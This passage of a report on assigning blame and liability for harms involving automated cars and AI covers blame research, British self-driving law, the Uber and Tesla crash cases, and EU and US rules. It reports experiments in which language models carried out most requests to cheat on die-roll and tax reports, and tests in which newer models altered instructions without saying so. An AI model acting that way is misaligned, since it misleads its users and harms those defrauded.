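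*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes the *path model of blame*, developed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. In this model, people who judge an unintentional harm consider whether someone had an obligation to prevent it and whether that person could have done so. Beckers and colleagues' participants seem to have given nearly all the weight to the obligation.

#### The moral crumple zone

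Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Robyn's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the machine and the organisations behind it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a preliminary survey of fire-service staff, summarises Elish's point as disproportionate blame for operators who have limited control.

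"Disproportionate" implies a standard for how much blame the operator deserves. The table compares people's judgements with the two formal measures, neither of which was designed to provide such a standard.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | ResQu share of the person | People's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human second driver wrongly swerves | Person 1, machine 0 | Needs data on many trips | Person 87, machine 16 |
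| Machine errs and human second driver does not step in | 1 each | Needs data on many trips | Person 73, machine 57 |
| Driver has too little time to take over | 1 or 0, depending on whether a takeover counts as possible | Near 0 if drivers rarely change the outcome | Driver most responsible |
| Dairy operator obeys a false alert | 1 | 0 | Four of five employees: high |

People's judgements agree well with the degree of responsibility when only one driver errs. When both err, participants blame the machine less than the person, although the formula gives no reason to do so, since either could have saved the pedestrian. Saying that a person has duties and a machine has none is not enough to justify the difference, because the manufacturer also has duties and participants held it to them less strictly.

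The measures give very different results in the dairy case. The milk would have survived if the operator had not pressed the button, so the operator's degree of responsibility is 1. But if the operator thought the tank was empty, the degree of blame is only about 0.00003, the chance that the tank still held milk. The managers' verdict agrees with the first figure and the operator's with the second, so they may partly be disagreeing about whether to judge the result or the decision. ResQu's value of zero also supports the operator, but for a different reason, since it is an average over all alerts, nearly all of which are true.

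The ambulance survey cites earlier work in which people attributed less responsibility to humans as vehicles became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control. The risk of a moral crumple zone seems greatest at intermediate levels of automation, when the machine does most of the driving but a person can still steer.

### Cheating through a machine

The layers can also affect what people are willing to do before any harm occurs. Someone who delegates a task to a machine can benefit from a dishonest result without lying themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments to measure how often people do this.

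In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, whatever the die had shown. The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
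| Rules | Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants mostly stayed honest when they had to spell out the lie in rules, but mostly did not when they could set a goal and leave the method to the program. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

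The classification may exaggerate the effect of the dial. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into groups.

When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, human and machine agents differed mainly in how they responded. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of their instructions in the die task asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between instructions for machines and for people. In a second task, participants had to declare earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare about 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human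 agents. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

The researchers tried adding three warnings, to the models' standing instructions or at the end of the participant's request. In the die task, GPT-4 usually became honest with any of them. The other three models still mostly cheated unless the request ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. Such a ban is hard to use widely because someone has to write one for each task.

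All four models are now old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current ones. AlShikh's 2026 tests showed a different problem in newer models, which sometimes altered lawful instructions without disclosing it. The results for the dial and the training data are likely to hold for longer, because those experiments concerned what people ask for and used simple programs instead of language models.

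Delegation can improve people's behaviour as well as worsen it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The harmful effect also predates AI. The same paper describes an experiment in which people who had to choose a human agent to share out money preferred agents who would give little away, and donations fell.

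The formal measures give very different results for a participant who sets the dial to "maximize profit". The program then produces every false report by itself, so the participant's share is zero if ResQu is applied only to those reports. But the participant's degree of responsibility for the cheating is 1, because the reports would have been true with the dial at "maximize accuracy". Under Hilbert's definition, the human intention also lies in choosing the goal. A measure that covers only the time when a machine is running therefore omits the contribution of the person who chose its goal.

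Fleet companies could face the same temptation. A manager who would never write a rule telling cars to speed on dark roads might still turn up a setting called "punctuality" without asking how the software achieves it. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do. They also recommend always giving people the option to do the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the language-model studies said they would prefer in future.

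## How the law divides liability

Courts use different tests to decide who goes to prison and who pays for an injury. To convict a driver, a criminal court must find that the driver committed an offence. In a negligence case, a civil court must find that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful.

### Supervising drivers and users-in-charge

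In Britain, the person in the driver's seat of an automated car is responsible for nearly all of the driving or almost none, depending on whether someone has to watch the road. Under *The Highway Code*, the official rules for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, drivers who use assisted features such as lane-keeping remain responsible for the driving at all times. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes an exception for self-driving vehicles, but counts a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

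The example car fails this test because its user has to watch and take over, so in Britain the user would be its driver throughout the trip. The two-second warning would make little legal difference, since a driver should be watching before any warning sounds. A prosecutor would compare the user with a careful and competent driver on the same dark road. A judge might be lenient in light of Bainbridge's evidence that people cannot keep up this kind of attention for long, but the duty would still be the user's.

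If the manufacturer redesigned the car so that nobody had to watch, and the government authorised it, the car would need an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the manufacturer, that was generally responsible for keeping its driving safe and legal. Whenever the software was driving, the person in the seat would be a "user-in-charge" and would not be criminally liable for how it drove.

| | Supervising driver | User-in-charge |
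|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Required | Not required |
| The software speeds | Driver may be guilty | User is not guilty |
| The car needs a person to take over | Driver should be ready to act at once | User must take control within a set period |
| Being drunk, disqualified or asleep | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Unpaid tolls | Driver's responsibility | User's responsibility |

A request to take over, called a transition demand, must give the user enough time to prepare and take control. The car has to drive safely in the meantime, sound another alert when the time runs out, and deal safely with a user who has not responded. The example car gave its user two seconds. The Act does not set a minimum, but the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) notes that a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds,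 after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

The user's immunity extends to a collision just after a handover if the software had made it unavoidable before the handover and the user then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would. The immunity normally ends if the user has not taken over by the end of the transition period, but it continues if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the user not taking over. Users also lose immunity if they tamper with the car to engage the software where it is not authorised.

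Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, users who claim immunity must prove that they were in charge of the car but not driving it, and that the transition period had not ended. If they instead offer enough evidence that the car dealt badly with a missed handover, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Whether someone gets a criminal record could therefore depend on the car's logs. Users commit a separate offence if they engage the software when the car is in an obviously dangerous state, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if someone dies as a result.

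If the car breaks a traffic rule, the self-driving entity faces regulatory sanctions rather than prosecution in the user's place. Regulators can fine it, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. The entity can still be prosecuted for misleading regulators about safety or ignoring their formal notices. Independent inspectors will investigate accidents to establish causes without assigning blame. If the redesigned car hit a cyclist, there might therefore be no conviction, although the regulator could take every car of that type off the road.

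A car with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys and respond to problems. The fleet company could take on this role if it stopped requiring anyone to sit in the driver's seat.

Most of this system is not yet in operation. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services began in May 2026, but that much of the rest depends on further regulations. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the government expects to complete the system in the second half of 2027.

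The government also has to settle how safe a self-driving car must be. Its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver. This standard is higher than that of an average driver, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a still higher standard, but the government objected that nobody had defined one that regulators could measure.

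Because liability depends so much on whether a person has to watch, a manufacturer could leave its customers responsible by classifying its software as assistance while advertising it as if it could drive alone. From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to users in the UK may call a vehicle "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" only if the government has listed or authorised it as such. They may still use these words for individual features, such as "autonomous emergency braking". More generally, the Act makes it an offence to mislead users into thinking that an unauthorised car can safely drive itself.

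### Uber in Tempe and Tesla in Key Largo

The British immunity does not protect safety drivers, which was Rafaela Vasquez's job when an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving.

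Vasquez was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers poorly and lacking safeguards against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

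Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In 2019, prosecutors in one Arizona county concluded they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits this outcome, although Vasquez was also careless by any ordinary standard.

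In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury could assign part of the fault to the manufacturer. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. He was travelling at about 62 miles an hour and had bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

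Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, was on. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the software's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

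Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these shares have to add up to 100%, but they do not determine what each party finally pays. Tesla's part of the compensation was $42.6 million, but the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, argues that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to add safety features that are not industry standard. If the appeals court agrees, a manufacturer could defend a weak driver-monitoring system by showing that its competitors' systems were no better.

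Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict. Failing that, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

The two cases show that who can be held liable depends partly on the type of proceeding. A civil jury can assign a driver two-thirds of the fault and still make the manufacturer pay, but a criminal court cannot convict a company that prosecutors have not charged. The comparison is imperfect, because Vasquez was testing a car for her employer and McGee was driving his own.

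### Providers, deployers and overseers in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties before anything goes wrong. It distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and market it under their own name, and deployers, which use the system in their work. These roles correspond roughly to the manufacturer and the fleet company in the car example.

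The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Cars mostly fall outside these rules because the EU regulates them through its system of vehicle approval. If an employer buys a screening program, the duties are as follows:

- **The provider** must assess and reduce risks, check the quality of the training data, document the system, make it record events automatically, and explain its limits. It must also design the program so that people can oversee it.
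- **The deployer** must follow the instructions, monitor how the program works, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious problems. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- **The overseers** must be able to understand the program's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and reject its recommendations or stop it. The provider and deployer are responsible for making this possible.

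An employer cannot meet its duty by assigning a junior recruiter to approve 500 rejections an hour if the recruiter has no power to change any of them. This is close to the rule from Flemisch's group that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. The AI Act puts the burden on the organisations and creates no separate penalty for an overseer who misses a mistake, but it does not prevent an employer from blaming the recruiter internally.

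A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, can take on the provider's duties. The fleet company in the car example would be in a similar position if it rewrote the driving software and sold the result under its own brand.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

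Violating the AI Act can lead to large fines, but the Act does not give injured people a general right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it. Victims therefore have to rely on national law and the EU's rules for defective products.

### Is the software an agent or a product?

American courts have applied older law to AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected. He alleged that the software discriminated against applicants based on race, age and disability.

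Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the federal court let the main discrimination claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the court allowed Mobley to pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

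In the 2024 ruling, the employers were the principals, their agent was Workday rather than its software, and the court had not found anyone liable. Hilbert instead describes the case as one in which a court held a company that had deployed AI liable as a principal for what its agent did. The difference affects whom agency law can reach. Hilbert worries that it covers the deployer but perhaps not the company that shaped the system. If a supplier can be the deployer's agent, the law can reach both.

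In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as speech at that stage and let product liability claims about the app's design proceed. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed technology while knowing the risks. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

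A related case about social media, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, did reach a jury. The companies relied on Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. As Hilbert explains, the judge held that the law protected decisions about publishing content, but not design choices such as beauty filters and features that maximise the time people spend on a platform. The jury awarded damages against Meta and Google. The ruling on design may help plaintiffs in chatbot cases, although design is harder to separate from content when a chatbot writes its own messages.

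Agency law bases liability on the function that one party delegated to another, and product liability law bases it on how the manufacturer designed the product. If the example car hit a cyclist in the United States, a lawyer could bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer for software that detects cyclists poorly at night. A claim against the fleet company would more naturally concern its own negligence in choosing the road.

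California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

If the example car had learned by itself to neglect the roadside, AB 316 would prevent the manufacturer from defending a negligence case in California simply by saying that the car had acted alone. That is the crudest version of Matthias's argument. The manufacturer could still make the more serious version, that no careful engineer would have foreseen the habit, and the court would have to consider it.

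### Compensation without fault

Strict liability makes foreseeability less important. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold when they judge this. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer of the car that learned to neglect the roadside would therefore probably have to compensate the cyclist, even if none of its engineers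 deserved blame.

In most cases, the manufacturer can still avoid liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. It is not enough that its own engineers failed to notice. If a simple test would have revealed the car's behaviour, this defence would fail. Member states can exclude the defence for some products.

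The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose what it knows about a product, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This presumption resembles the one Hilbert wants for opaque AI systems.

However, the rules mainly cover defects, and a poor decision about how to use a product is not a defect. If the manufacturer had clearly prohibited night driving and the fleet company had ignored the prohibition, the cyclist might have a better claim against the fleet company for negligence.

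Insurers can pay victims before anyone has settled who was responsible. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured when an insured, officially listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The RAC Foundation's *Automated vehicles prompt change to Highway Code* (2022) quotes the official position that insurers, not drivers, will be liable for such claims. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that the 2024 Act builds on this arrangement.

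A car that needs a supervising driver does not qualify as self-driving. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) objected to such a narrow definition, arguing that people injured by partially automated cars would have to bring costly and complex product liability claims.

That somewhat overstates the problem, since a victim can often claim on the driver's ordinary insurance by proving that the driver was negligent. But in the example, the cyclist's easiest way to get compensation would then be to blame the user, who had the least control in the last two seconds. If the court decided that the user had done everything a careful driver could, the cyclist would have to sue one of the companies instead. Under a rule that guaranteed automatic payment, the cyclist would not have this reason to blame the user.

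Some compensation schemes require even less proof. Hilbert describes an American fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators must also pay into a common insurance fund. A similar fund for AI could help with Hilbert's problem of many contributors. But if every company paid the same amount, a careless developer would have little financial reason to improve, so payments would have to depend on risk or past harm.

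These arrangements affect Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four responsibility gaps in different ways. Compensation leaves the culpability gap open and can widen the gap in moral accountability. An insurer might pay the cyclist within a month, and nobody would then have to explain why the car reacted late. Disclosure in court can provide an explanation, but only if the case reaches that stage.

Strict liability better supports active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. A manufacturer that expects to pay for every injury caused by a defect has a reason to look for defects, including those no court would blame it for missing. Britain goes further by requiring one named organisation, the self-driving entity, to keep each authorised car safe throughout its use. The 2024 Act also addresses public accountability by requiring a public register of these entities and letting the government demand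 information from them, though these measures do not guarantee that the government will publish what it learns.

Some people have proposed making the machine itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an "electronic personality" for robots, but Bertolini and Episcopo report that the idea gained little support, and a 2020 proposal from the Parliament appeared to rule it out. The best argument for personhood is practical, and Bertolini and Episcopo accept a limited form of it only on practical grounds. Burgess thinks that responsibility could extend to AI agents when tracing it to people becomes impractical. A victim could then sue the agent and collect from assets or insurance held in its name. The main objection is that a machine has only the money that people give it. An owner could give it too little to cover the harm it causes, leaving the victim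 with a worthless claim. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring adequate insurance, but they can already require owners to carry insurance without making the machine a person.
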